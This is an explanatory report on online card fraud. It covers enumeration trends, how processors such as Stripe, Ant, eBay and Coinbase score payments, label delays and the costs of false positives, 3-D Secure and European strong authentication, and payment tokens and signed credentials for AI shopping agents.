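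In the second half of 2024, Visa saw hundreds of millions of suspected enumeration payments, 22 per cent more than in the previous six months. These payments involved only 8 per cent more card numbers, so attackers made about 13 per cent more attempts per number. Visa estimated that enumeration led to around 1.1 billion dollars of fraud in one year, and it has given no newer dollar total.

Since then the losses have fallen. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) shows that they were 16 per cent lower in the second half of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. In November 2026 Visa (2026) reported that losses in the first half of 2026 were 21.4 per cent lower than a year earlier. If losses in early 2025 were running at 1.1 billion dollars a year, the total for the twelve months to June 2026 would be about 0.9 billion.

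Attempts, by contrast, rose 35 per cent in the year to the first half of 2026, so losses per attempt fell by about 42 per cent. Visa credits its operations centre, which blocked three times as many enumeration payments as in the previous six months. This is plausible, but many more guesses with little chance of success would also lower the loss per attempt, even if Visa had blocked none of them. Visa has not estimated what losses would have been without the extra blocking.

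Visa thinks AI has made existing attacks faster and larger without creating new categories of fraud. It says criminals now use AI agents to automate tasks such as testing payment controls.

### Fewer working cards

Blocking an enumeration attack directly reduces the supply of stolen cards, because the attacker needs the guesses to get usable details to sell. Blocking tests of complete details has a weaker effect, because the thief still has the cards but must attempt actual purchases to find out which ones work. This is a modest handicap when seven in ten cards on a list work, but a greater one for old or recycled lists in which most cards no longer work.

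Detection can also make a working card useless after it has passed a test. Visa alerts issuers to accounts that testers have tried, and an issuer can then replace the card or watch it more closely. Replacing every such card would be expensive and would annoy customers, many of whom would never have suffered fraud, so an issuer may reasonably wait.

Many tested cards go on sale long after they are tested. Visa examined data recovered from two carding shops, BidenCash and B1ack's Stash, and linked 85 to 93 per cent of the accounts to enumeration attacks at least twelve months earlier. It concludes that criminals hold cards back until banks and cardholders have stopped paying attention.

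The figures do not establish that motive. Carding shops also recycle old data, which would produce the same delay. Attackers make hundreds of millions of enumeration payments every six months, so they may have tried a large share of all cards at some point, including cards stolen in other ways. Visa does not compare these cards with cards that never appeared in a shop, or say how many of the exposed cards still worked. Either issuers had left most of these known targets active for a year, or the shops were mostly offering cards that no longer worked, which are common.

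Visa recovered over 1,200 per cent more card details from data breaches in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, according to *AI automates attacks against third-party payment providers* (2026), a summary of the November report in The New Statesman, a Ghanaian newspaper. A few large breaches could account for a jump of that size, and Visa can warn issuers about the details it recovers, so the increase does not necessarily mean that criminals have more working cards.

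Better detection of card testing mainly means that a fraudster who wants a service, rather than a list of working cards to resell, must try more cards. It does not shorten how long they can use a service they have already bought. The seller may never learn that the card was tested, since the test probably took place at another company's checkout and Visa sends its warning to the issuer.

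## How processors score a payment for fraud

A burst of card tests consists of many similar payments, but someone who already has a working stolen card and wants 100 dollars of software credit makes only one payment. The processor has to judge that payment individually, using a fraud score, which is a model's estimate of how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. If the processor blocks the payment, the thief gets no service. Otherwise the service starts, and someone has to discover the fraud later.

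### From checkout to decision

Scoring has to finish while the customer waits. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the process at Ant International, a payments company whose businesses include Antom and AlipayHK. When someone pays by card, one system collects the details of the payment and looks up what the same user, card and device have done before. The lookup takes 50 to 60 milliseconds. A second system runs the model, which takes another 47 milliseconds on average to return a score. A third applies the company's rules and a cap on the share of payments Ant will stop, then issues the decision. Ant allows 250 milliseconds for the whole process.

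The model works with features, which are facts or summaries calculated from the raw data. Examples in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat's 2018 talk about Stripe's system, include whether the customer's internet address is in the card's home country and how many times issuers declined the card in the past day. Stripe's *How we built it*, which one of its engineers wrote in about 2023, adds the number of cards used from the same internet address. No single feature is enough to identify fraud, since travellers pay from abroad and a whole office may share one address. Stripe's Radar therefore weighs more than 1,000 characteristics together, in under 100 milliseconds.

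Engineers look for new features by studying past attacks, with mixed success. Stripe once added a feature indicating whether a seller was under a distributed attack, but it helped less than expected because the model was already inferring this from other features.

The processor then acts on the score. In Stripe's current documentation, *Transaction risk prevention* describes a score from 0 to 99, with elevated risk starting at 65 and high risk at 75. By default, Stripe blocks high-risk payments and allows the rest. A seller can also have a person review elevated-risk payments, or challenge the customer with 3-D Secure. Stripe is now replacing the single score with several specialised models. According to Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls*, each seller chooses a setting that favours protection, revenue or a balance of the two, and Stripe sets the thresholds to match.

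Stripe blocks a high-risk payment before the request reaches the issuer, but in its example of a reviewed payment, the issuer has already approved it. A shop can hold a parcel until the review is finished, but if a software company adds credit immediately, the customer may spend it before then.

### What each party knows

As in the earlier 100-dollar purchase, each party sees only part of the evidence.

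| Party | Knows most about | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | the order, the customer's account, and what the customer does after paying | the card's use elsewhere |
| Processor | the same card, device or email address at other sellers it serves | payments handled by rival processors |
| Card network | payments and issuers' replies across thousands of banks | the order and the customer's behaviour on the site |
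| Issuer | the cardholder's spending history and reports of fraud | the device and the order, unless the seller sends these details |

A processor is most useful to a seller when the customer is new, because it may have handled the customer's card before. Stripe's *Fraud prevention and risk management vendor RFP template*, a guide for companies choosing a fraud-prevention supplier, puts the chance that a card has already appeared on Stripe's network at 92 per cent. If the card is stolen, though, most of its history belongs to the real cardholder, and the processor has to notice that the latest payment does not fit.

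Processors often have little payment history to compare. Han and colleagues found that 77 per cent of payments at a mix of businesses that included online shops, travel companies and AI services had no earlier events on record, compared with 31 per cent at a large online marketplace. In a separate test, payment histories were the most useful of the model's three kinds of input. Without them, its average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fraud above genuine payments, fell from 3.9 to 1.1 per cent. A company that sells services mainly to new customers may therefore get much less help from such a model than a marketplace with regular shoppers.

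The parties partly make up for these gaps by sharing scores. Visa's Advanced Authorization system scores payments across its network for issuers, according to *Advanced fraud detection using machine learning models* (2025). Stripe provides a similar score to businesses that issue cards through it. In turn, a processor or network can use an issuer's refusal as evidence when it judges the next attempt.

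### Boosted trees, neural networks and foundation models

A decision tree sorts payments by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the amount exceeds 50 dollars. A single tree makes many mistakes, so a boosted-tree model adds up the results of hundreds of trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. These models run quickly and handle tables of features well. Their main weakness is that engineers must summarise a customer's history in advance as features, such as the number of payments in the past hour. If nobody has created a feature for a pattern, the trees will probably miss it.

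A neural network passes the features through layers of simple calculations and adjusts the weights in those calculations during training. Until mid-2022 Radar combined a neural network with boosted trees. Removing the trees alone would have cut recall, the share of fraud that the model catches, by 1.5 per cent. Stripe considered that unacceptable, so it redesigned the network with several parallel branches. Training time fell by more than 85 per cent, to less than two hours, and Stripe could experiment with ten times as much data, which improved the model further.

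Transaction foundation models add an earlier stage of training, in which a model learns the usual patterns in an enormous collection of payments without any record of which were fraudulent. Its developers then adapt it to fraud detection with a smaller set of known cases. Examples include Stripe's Payments Foundation Model and the bank Revolut's PRAGMA, which *CADENCE* (2026) describes. Revolut trained PRAGMA on 24 billion events from 26 million users, using the same fill-in-the-gaps method as Stripe. PRAGMA shows how an issuer can use a customer's whole banking history to detect fraud.

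Visa has described two such models. *TransactionGPT* (2025) reports a 22 per cent relative improvement over the company's existing model on a measure of anomaly detection. *TREASURE* (2025), whose model also uses network signals such as issuers' response codes, reports a 111 per cent improvement in detecting abnormal behaviour. We can't tell from these percentages how much fraud the models would stop, because the starting points are unknown.

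Ant's experiment is more informative because it used live payments, assigned at random. Its new model has about 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and combines payment histories, ordinary features and a map of connections between users. Ant compared it with regularly retrained boosted trees and an older neural network. From 8 June to 2 August 2026, the three models scored payments without stopping any, so Ant could later check which had turned out badly. The 0.5 per cent of payments scored as riskiest contained 7.4 per cent of all the bad payments for the boosted trees, 16.5 per cent for the older network and 29.8 per cent for the new model, compared with 0.5 per cent for a random choice.

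From 3 August to 14 October, each model's scores determined which 0.5 per cent of payments were stopped. The chargeback rate was 28 per cent lower under the new model than under the boosted trees, or 26 per cent lower after adjusting for payment dates. Han and colleagues give more prominence to a 38 per cent fall across several payment businesses. The 28 per cent figure is easier to interpret because it covers only the weeks when the models' scores were used to stop payments. Ant stopped counting chargebacks on 25 October, 11 days after the last payments, so many disputes were probably still to come. This affected all three groups, so the comparison between them is more reliable than any individual rate.

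The early training also reduced the number of known frauds the model needed. At two groups of sellers, a model given the early training and then a quarter of the fraud records ranked payments better than an identical network given all the records but no early training. The advantage was larger in the Hong Kong business, where Ant had only 732 examples of bad payments.

### Why most flagged payments can be genuine

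Because fraud is rare, an accurate model can still flag more genuine payments than fraudulent ones, as in the card-testing example. Suppose, for illustration, that a processor handles 100,000 payments, of which 200 are fraudulent. If its model catches 80 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the genuine payments, it flags 160 fraudulent payments and 499 genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
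|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Genuine | 499 | 99,301 | 99,800 |
| Total | 659 | 99,341 | 100,000 |

The model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 24 per cent (160 of 659). The model wrongly flags only a small share of genuine customers, but they outnumber fraudsters 499 to 1, so there are more false flags than correct ones.

Stripe's own figures give a similar result. One of its engineers wrote that about one payment in 1,000 was fraudulent and that Radar wrongly blocked 0.1 per cent of legitimate payments. A million payments would then include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 legitimate payments blocked by mistake, so even if Radar blocked every fraud, about half of its blocks would be wrong.

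The rarity of fraud also makes training harder. A model that approved all 100,000 payments would be right 99.8 per cent of the time but miss every fraud. Developers therefore often give fraud extra weight or leave out most of the genuine payments. Both methods make the model overestimate the risk of ordinary payments, so developers then have to correct its probabilities.

### When blocking a payment pays

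Whether a 24 per cent chance of fraud justifies a block depends on what the seller would earn from a genuine customer and lose to a thief. Suppose the price is A and the seller's margin is a share m of it, so that supplying the service costs (1 − m)A. Let F be the fee for a dispute and p the probability of fraud. A genuine customer brings in a profit of mA. With a thief, the seller returns the price, has already spent (1 − m)A on the service, and pays F. The expected profit from accepting the payment is therefore

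(1 − p)mA − p[(1 − m)A + F] = mA − p(A + F).

Blocking earns nothing, so it pays when this amount is negative, which means when

p > mA / (A + F).

For a 100-dollar payment with a 15-dollar dispute fee, a software company with a 90 per cent margin should block only when the chance of fraud exceeds 78 per cent, because a thief costs it 25 dollars and a lost customer costs it 90. A company that rents out computing power at a 30 per cent margin should block above 26 per cent, because a thief costs it 85 dollars and a lost customer costs it 30.

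The formula gives very different results for the two companies if they block all 659 flagged payments. The software company would avoid 4,000 dollars of losses but give up about 45,000 dollars of profit. The computing company would avoid 13,600 dollars of losses and give up about 15,000 dollars of profit, so it would nearly break even. Both would do better to block only the highest-scoring payments. A challenge makes sense at a lower probability of fraud than a block does, because most genuine customers can pass it and complete the purchase.

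Stripe describes its older risk score as the probability of a fraudulent dispute or an issuer fraud report. If a score of 75, Stripe's default threshold, meant a 75 per cent chance of fraud, a seller would need a margin of about 86 per cent to break even on average on 100-dollar sales with that score. A computing company with a lower margin that kept the default would accept many payments that it should expect to lose money on.

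The formula leaves out profit from a customer's later purchases. If a new customer at the computing company would bring in another 60 dollars of profit later, and a wrongful block drives that customer away for good, the threshold rises from 26 to 51 per cent. If a thief could instead keep running up bills, costing the company another 100 dollars in computing before it noticed the fraud, the threshold falls from 26 to 14 per cent.

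The formula assumes that the thief uses everything the seller supplies. If the computing company cut off a thief halfway through the 100 dollars of credit, it would spend 35 dollars on computing instead of 70, and the threshold would rise to about 38 per cent. A seller that detects fraud quickly after the purchase can therefore accept payments with a higher risk of fraud, so a lenient checkout does not necessarily give thieves a long time to use the service.

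### Labels that arrive late or mislead

A model's fraud labels come mostly from cardholders' disputes, and a cardholder may take weeks to notice a strange charge.

A bank's investigators can check only a few alerts, but their verdicts come back quickly, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains. Labels for the remaining payments arrive days later. Andrea Dal Pozzolo, Gianluca Bontempi and colleagues studied this delay in 2015 and 2018, and proposed using both the verdicts and the later labels. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), which Bontempi also co-wrote, describes training one model on the investigated alerts and another on the delayed labels, then taking a weighted average of their scores. If a single model were trained on everything, the fresh verdicts could have little influence because the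 old labels far outnumber them.

*The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured how quickly one system blocked compromised cards. Only 1 per cent were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30 per cent within a day, while most took up to a week or ten days. But more than 90 per cent of the accounts had at least one further transaction within a day, and these later transactions can make an earlier one look suspicious before anybody complains. A processor that rescores old payments could therefore warn a seller while a fraudulent customer is still using the service.

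Developers usually wait much longer than ten days so that slow disputes can arrive. In Manapat's example, Stripe left a gap of 60 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports that observation windows of 120 days or more are common in payment systems. A longer wait makes the labels more complete, but it also leaves the model more out of date.

Monitoring the model without labels only partly solves this problem. It can detect a change in the mix of payments, but *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that it cannot detect a change in which payments are fraudulent unless the mix changes too. If thieves began buying the same small amounts of credit as ordinary customers, the payments would look much the same as before while losses grew.

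Tan, Ma and Zhang (2026), researchers at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, tested how much this delay matters during a sudden attack. In *SR-Fraud*, they replayed nine weeks of payments, not necessarily all by card, and gave the models the labels about two weeks late. In the eighth week an attack produced 206 small frauds. Compared with boosted trees that were never updated, regularly retrained trees caught 9 percentage points more of these frauds, and a system built around a large language model caught 42 points more. The language model compared each payment with the customer's recent behaviour. Each week a separate language-model agent studied the system's mistakes and proposed extra rules, and a conventional program adopted only those that past outcomes supported.

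The language model blocked slightly more payments than the trees, about 6 per cent against 5, but this does not explain most of the difference. It took nearly one and a half seconds per payment on average, so Tan and colleagues propose using it as a second check on doubtful payments, after a faster model has screened everything. The customer's history was essential, because a language model that received only the current payment performed worse than the trees.

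Even a label that arrives on time may be wrong. In a 2026 survey discussed below, sellers believed that 17 per cent of the fraud disputes they received came from customers who had made the purchase themselves. A model trained on these disputes learns to predict complaints as well as theft. Stolen-card payments can also look genuine in the processor's records, because some issuers settle these cases internally and never report them to the card network. Stripe now gives separate scores for the chance of a fraud dispute, the chance of an issuer fraud report, and the chance that a payment is fraudulent whether or not anyone reports it. The last score is the most relevant to theft but the hardest to check.

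### Payments whose outcome nobody learns

When a processor blocks a payment, no cardholder will ever dispute it, so the processor cannot find out whether the block was right. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from delay in receiving labels, the records of whether payments were fraudulent. Delays unconnected with the model or the outcome make measurements of the model's performance out of date but otherwise unbiased. The measurements are biased if the model's own decisions determine which labels exist, and waiting does not correct this because the missing labels never arrive.

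Manapat describes how this affected Stripe, which trained a model on 2013 payments and began blocking new payments with high scores. A year later, the company trained the same kind of model on newer payments, and it performed much worse. The first model had blocked the most obvious fraud, so the second had few examples of it to learn from. Changes in criminals' behaviour could not account for such a large drop in performance.

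Stripe's remedy was to let through a small random share of the payments it would otherwise have blocked. In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the blocking threshold, and the processor lets 5 per cent of these, or 5,000, proceed. If 4,000 of them prove fraudulent, the high-scoring group probably contains 80,000 frauds. If another 10,000 frauds turn up among the low-scoring payments, the model has identified 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89 per cent. Its precision is 80 per cent. In training, each of the 5,000 payments counts 20 times, because it represents 20 high-scoring payments.

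This information costs money because most of those 5,000 payments are fraudulent. Stripe therefore let through more payments near the threshold, where it was least certain, and very few with the highest scores. But a payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being let through counts 10,000 times if it is, so a single one could make the estimated recall jump. According to its current documentation, Stripe still alters the reported scores of a small subset of payments to measure false positives and recall.

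Insurers face the same choice when they decide which claims to investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows that a model can learn the wrong signs of fraud if insurers investigate only the most suspicious claims, and recommends adding some randomness to the selection.

eBay has tried to learn from blocked payments without letting any through. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, combined about 2.1 million approved payments with 3.9 million blocked ones. These numbers describe the training data and do not show what share of its payments eBay blocks. The system learns by earning points for good decisions, once before the issuer receives the request and again after the issuer replies. For approved payments, the points depend on whether fraud occurred. For blocked payments,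 they depend mainly on how risky eBay's newest boosted-tree model considers the payment.

A language model wrote the scoring formula. It proposed ten formulas in each of 40 rounds, and eBay trained a system on each valid one and kept the best. The winning formula did not use the older risk scores that had led to the blocks, although the researchers had expected it to compare them with the newest scores.

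On payments from April to July 2026, the new system reached a precision of 55 per cent when it caught 80 per cent of fraud by value. eBay's existing boosted trees reached 47 per cent, and a version of the new system trained only on approved payments reached about 50. Training on blocked payments therefore seems to have helped. The benefit was less consistent when the system had to catch 90 per cent of fraud, where the version trained only on approved payments did better in three of the four months. Because the test needed known outcomes, it covered only payments that eBay had approved and cannot show whether the new system classifies blocked payments correctly. Qu and colleagues warn against treating its predictions as true labels.

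### Detection rates and false positives in practice

Companies rarely publish both how much fraud they catch and how many genuine customers they turn away. The available results use different measures.

| System | Fraud caught | Effect on genuine payments |
|---|---|---|
| Stripe Radar, about 2023 | not published | 0.1% wrongly blocked |
| eBay boosted trees, 2026 | 80% by value | 53% of the value flagged was genuine |
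| eBay new system, 2026 | 80% by value | 45% of the value flagged was genuine |
| Ant boosted trees, 2026 | 7.4% of bad payments | at most 0.5% of all payments flagged |
| Ant foundation model, 2026 | 29.8% of bad payments | at most 0.5% of all payments flagged |

The table does not show that eBay detects fraud better than Ant. eBay's researchers lowered the threshold until the models caught 80 per cent of fraud, however many genuine payments they also flagged, whereas Ant fixed the number of flags in advance. As the models catch more fraud, a larger share of the payments they flag are genuine. When eBay's boosted trees had to catch 90 per cent of fraud by value, their precision fell from 47 to 30 per cent.

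An unchanged model's precision still changes over time. At the 80 per cent level, eBay's boosted trees had 61 per cent precision in April and 19 per cent in May. A company that set its threshold in April could have wrongly blocked far more customers in May.

Sellers' own estimates are much less precise. The Merchant Risk Council's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* surveyed 1,278 people who manage payments and fraud at online sellers in 37 countries. The council is a trade association, and Visa co-sponsored the survey. On average, respondents reported that they rejected 5.2 per cent of orders on suspicion of fraud and that 3.5 per cent of accepted orders were fraudulent, up from 3.0 per cent a year earlier.

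Those fraud rates look too high for stolen cards alone. Respondents also put their losses to payment fraud at 3.5 per cent of revenue, roughly 17 times the rate of about 0.2 per cent on most American online debit payments. The survey covers more payment methods and countries, and some sellers may have included friendly fraud or refund abuse, while others may have guessed.

The estimates of false positives are equally doubtful. Sixteen per cent of respondents put their rate at 2 per cent or less, 38 per cent at between 2 and 5 per cent, 27 per cent at between 5 and 10 per cent, and 13 per cent at above 10 per cent. If these are shares of all orders, two in five sellers believe they wrongly reject more than 5 per cent of orders, yet the average rate for all rejections, correct or not, is only about 5 per cent. Some respondents may instead have given the share of rejected orders that were genuine,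 but those estimates would be surprisingly low, given that about half the value flagged by eBay's models was genuine.

The council's members reported much better results than other large sellers. They found fraud in 0.3 per cent of the orders they accepted, compared with 4.0 per cent for the other sellers, and rejected 2.8 per cent of orders, compared with 5.2 per cent. Their lower rejection rate therefore did not come from accepting more fraud. Members may have better tools and more experienced staff, but only 63 of them answered the questions on fraud, and they were more likely than other large sellers to be in North America and to sell digital goods.

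Members also screened fewer orders by hand, 8 per cent against 22 per cent at other large sellers. Across the whole survey, the Merchant Risk Council found that manual screening had fallen from 25 per cent of orders in 2024 to 21 per cent, and that reviewers declined 18 per cent of the orders they checked. More sellers now have a reason to cut this work, as 29 per cent name lower operating costs as their main aim in managing fraud, up from 10 per cent in 2024.

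## Identity checks and restricted card credentials

A fraud score relies on indirect evidence about who is paying. A seller can seek more direct evidence by asking for details a thief may not have or by having the issuer contact the cardholder.

### Address checks and security codes

An issuer that checks the billing address usually compares only the house number and postcode. It reports a full match, a partial match or no match. The issuer may approve the payment even if the address doesn't match, and the seller then decides whether to go ahead. A mismatch is weak evidence of fraud, because people move house and make typing errors. A match shows only that the customer knows the address, which carding shops often sell with the card number.

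Card industry rules forbid sellers from storing a card's printed security code after authorisation, so a thief who copies a seller's stored card numbers should not get the codes. But thieves can also capture the code as a shopper types it, using card-stealing software on a checkout page, or trick the shopper into entering it on a phishing page. A correct code shows that the customer has seen the card or has a full copy of its details.

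Neither check involves the cardholder, and neither normally moves the loss from the seller to the issuer.

### How 3-D Secure works

3-D Secure adds a separate exchange with the issuer before authorisation. When a customer orders 100 dollars of software credit, the seller's checkout sends the card network the card number, the amount, and details of the customer's device, email address and order. The network passes this information to the issuer, which usually would not otherwise have most of it.

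The issuer then assesses the risk. If the cardholder has used the same device before and the purchase looks normal, the issuer can confirm the customer's identity without asking for anything. The payments industry calls this the frictionless route, and the customer may notice only a short pause.

If the issuer has doubts, it challenges the customer, for example by asking them to approve the purchase in its banking app with a fingerprint or to type in a one-time passcode. If the customer passes, the issuer returns a cryptographic code, which the seller's processor attaches to the authorisation request. The issuer can still decline the payment at that stage, for instance because the account is empty.

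After a successful check by either route, the issuer generally bears fraud losses instead of the seller. This liability shift does not cover other complaints, such as that the service never worked, or, usually, later renewals that the seller charges without a new check.

With this shift, if a thief's 100-dollar order has passed 3-D Secure, the computing company in the earlier example earns its usual 30 dollars instead of losing 85. It then has less reason to refuse a doubtful customer or look for fraud after the sale, and it may never receive a chargeback that would reveal the fraud. The main drawback for the seller is that some genuine customers give up at the identity challenge.

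### Europe's strong customer authentication rule

European law requires identity checks by default for online card payments. Strong customer authentication (SCA) requires at least two of three kinds of proof, which are something the customer knows (such as a password), has (such as a phone) or is (such as a fingerprint). The details printed on a card do not count as proof. For online payments, the proof must also apply to one amount and one payee, so a passcode for a 20-euro order at a bookshop cannot approve a 500-euro order elsewhere. Most sellers use 3-D Secure to meet the rule.

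The rule has exemptions for small payments, sellers on a list the cardholder has approved, repeated payments of the same amount, and some secure corporate systems. Another exemption, transaction risk analysis, lets a payment company with a low fraud rate skip SCA on payments of up to 500 euros that it judges low-risk. This exemption accounted for about 29 per cent of remote card payments without SCA in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. A payment company that uses an exemption becomes liable for unauthorised payments, so a seller that requests one through its acquirer usually gives up the liability shift.

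The rule does not cover merchant-initiated payments, which the seller charges under an earlier agreement, as with many subscriptions. The customer must pass SCA when making the agreement but not for each later charge. Such payments made up 22 per cent of the remote payments without SCA. Payment companies classed another 26 per cent as outside the rule for other reasons. The EBA and ECB consider that share high and want to find out whether companies are applying the rule correctly.

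### Fraud rates with and without authentication

Within the European Economic Area (EEA), card payments without strong customer authentication (SCA) had twice the fraud rate of payments with it in 2024. When the seller's acquirer was outside the EEA, the fraud rate by value was three times as high without SCA as with it. Both comparisons include purchases in shops, where entering a PIN counts as SCA and most contactless payments are exempt, so the ratios for online payments alone could be higher or lower.

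French figures separate the routes more clearly. They come from the Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement (OSMP), a payment-security body whose president is a deputy governor of the Banque de France. Beau and Lasalle (2026), in *Présentation du 10e rapport annuel*, give these rates for cards issued in France:

| Type of payment | 2024 (basis points) | 2025 (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
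| All online card payments | 15.5 | 12.4 |
| Online, with SCA | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Online, exempt from SCA, through 3-D Secure | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Online, exempt from SCA, outside 3-D Secure | 38.6 | 30.5 |
| Merchant-initiated | 31.4 | 22.2 |
| By phone or post | 27.1 | 32.2 |

Payments that passed SCA had a higher fraud rate than exempt payments that went through 3-D Secure. Issuers waive SCA for the payments that look safest, so the higher rate does not show that SCA causes fraud or fails to stop it. Suppose an issuer waives SCA on 1 million euros of low-risk payments, of which 500 euros are fraudulent. It requires SCA on another 1 million euros of riskier payments, which would otherwise have included 10,000 euros of fraud, and SCA stops all but 800 euros of it. The payments that passed SCA then have a fraud rate of about 8 basis points, compared with 5 for the exempt payments, even though SCA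 prevented 9,200 euros of fraud.

Comparisons with payments outside 3-D Secure can instead overstate the effect of SCA. Sellers that avoid 3-D Secure may have weaker controls or attract more fraud for other reasons, so the gap between 30.5 and 8.3 basis points does not show that SCA prevents nearly three-quarters of fraud. OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) suggests that some of the reported fraud on merchant-initiated payments consists of customers disputing subscriptions they did take out.

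Changes over time provide somewhat better evidence. Under a plan the OSMP began in June 2024, French issuers reject unauthenticated online payments outside 3-D Secure once a card's spending at one seller within 24 hours exceeds a limit. The limit fell in stages and reached one cent in January 2026 for sellers with an acquirer in the EEA. The OSMP has since extended limits to sellers elsewhere, at levels that depend on how widely each region uses 3-D Secure.

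Between 2024 and 2025, the share of online payments that used neither 3-D Secure nor a merchant-initiated agreement fell by 22 per cent, and the overall online fraud rate fell by 20 per cent. The OSMP credits its plan for the improvement. Moving payments to a safer route probably helped, but fraud rates also fell within each online route, so the shift cannot explain the whole improvement. Some criminals may also have switched to other payment methods. Fraud through online-banking transfers in France rose by 54 per cent in the same year.

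### When the cardholder approves the payment

Criminals can get past 3-D Secure by deceiving the cardholder, as with the one-time passcodes mentioned earlier. The EBA (2025) warns that they increasingly manipulate legitimate users into authenticating fraudulent payments. In France they often do this by phone while posing as the victim's bank.

The share of card fraud attributed to manipulation of the payer depends on the definition. The OSMP counts all fraud on card payments that passed SCA as manipulation. That came to 140 million euros in 2025, or about two-fifths of online fraud on French cards. The EBA and ECB attribute about 9 per cent of remote card fraud by value to manipulation of the payer.

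The French figure is probably too high, because it includes cases where a criminal got past the check without deceiving the cardholder, and genuine purchases that the cardholder later denied. The European figure may be too low, because a bank can reasonably record an order as the criminal's if the criminal placed it and the victim only read out a passcode.

By the end of 2026, the large French banks will let sellers show the frequency, amount and end date of a recurring payment in the 3-D Secure approval window. A cardholder who has been told to expect a refund might then notice that they are about to approve a subscription.

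### Tokens that replace card numbers

A token is a substitute card number that the card network can match to the real one. The network or issuer can restrict a token to one seller or one device, and token payments often carry a code that works only once. A thief who steals a restricted token from a shop's database therefore cannot use it elsewhere. The issuer can also cancel one token without replacing the card.

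Tokens protect card details from later theft, but they do not show that the person who entered the details was the cardholder. A thief who adds a stolen card to a phone gets a working token, so the identity check at set-up is important. Fraud on mobile payments with French cards fell from 1.6 to 0.9 basis points in 2025, which the OSMP attributes to issuers consistently requiring SCA when someone adds a card to a phone.

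Tokens can also outlast the card, because a network can link an existing token to a replacement card so that the cardholder's subscriptions continue. If an issuer replaces a stolen card but overlooks a token the thief created, a fraudulent subscription could also renew. Issuers can prevent this by cancelling tokens they do not recognise as the cardholder's.

### Payment credentials for AI agents

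Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have adapted tokens for customers who want an AI agent to buy things for them. The agent can pay without holding the real card number, and the token limits what it can spend.

In Visa's system, the customer adds a card to an account with the company that provides the agent. Visa offers an extra check of the card details at this point and issues a token for that agent. The customer also sets up a passkey, a digital key that stays on their device and unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. They use it to approve an instruction, such as buying running shoes for no more than 120 dollars. The agent can then request the credentials for that purchase, and the customer can change or cancel the instruction.

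Mastercard calls its version Agentic Tokens. Eco's *Mastercard Agent Pay explained*, a guide from a payments company, describes them as ordinary Mastercard tokens with added information about the agent and limits such as an expiry date. Existing payment systems can process them without changes. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* describes a tamper-resistant record of what the customer authorised, which Mastercard developed with Google. According to The Paypers' *[MPE 2026] Strategic talks*, an interview with the company, this record includes the customer's instructions, limits and consent, and the agent's actions. If an agent overspends, the customer, seller and issuer can compare its purchase with the instruction. The record is less useful if a thief gave the instruction, because it would show the thief's consent rather than the customer's.

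Stripe's equivalent is the Shared Payment Token, which it introduced in September 2025. When a customer confirms a purchase in an AI application, the application has Stripe issue a token that works for one seller, up to a set amount and until a set time. The seller charges the token through Stripe without seeing the card number. Stripe can also share its assessment of the fraud risk with the seller, who sees much less of the customer's behaviour when an agent does the shopping.

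These systems depend on a person to approve a purchase or set its limits. In June 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay for Machines, which is for automated payments that run continuously in the background. Mastercard still gives each agent a credential and a set of permissions, but an organisation can let the agent make many payments by card or stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady value.

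### Telling authorised agents from other bots

Many websites block automated visitors, so a seller needs to recognise an agent before the agent reaches the payment page. Visa announced the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to address this. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa first vets the agent. The approved agent then signs its messages to the seller's website with a secret key, and the seller, or a company that filters its traffic, checks the signature against a matching public key. Each signed message includes a time limit and its own identifier so that someone who copies it cannot reuse it later.

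Visa's *From bot to buyer* explains that the seller can also learn whether the agent is there to shop, which customer it represents and whether it can pay. A valid signature is good evidence that the message came from an approved agent, but the evidence about the customer comes from the card check and the passkey. A thief who passed both with a stolen card could therefore shop through a genuine agent.

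A missing signature is much less informative than a valid one, because an unsigned program may be testing stolen cards or may be a harmless agent whose developer has not joined Visa's scheme. The new credentials also limit only the agents that use them. An agent that operates a web browser can still try to pay by typing ordinary card details into a checkout form, as a person would.

### Adoption by late 2026

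The card networks have prepared for many more agent payments than they handle. Mastercard told The Paypers in 2026 that 99 per cent of issuers could support its agent tokens, though use was still at the pilot stage in several regions. It had completed live agent payments across Latin America and the Caribbean by March, and expected its first through European sellers or acquirers later that year.

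Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live operation in October 2026 and expected the number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). In the same week, Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that customers still made few purchases through such partners.

Trust in payments may not be the only obstacle. Visa (2026) tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks that required them to work out what a customer needed, then choose a suitable product or decline to buy. The models failed 42.8 per cent of attempts overall, although the best model passed 82.2 per cent. The test measured shopping skill, so it provides no evidence about fraud.

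Low adoption also limits how much the credentials protect sellers. A seller that refused every unsigned agent today would probably turn away many legitimate ones, so sellers still have to rely on fraud scores and 3-D Secure for most automated purchases.

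## When and how a fraudulent payment is reversed

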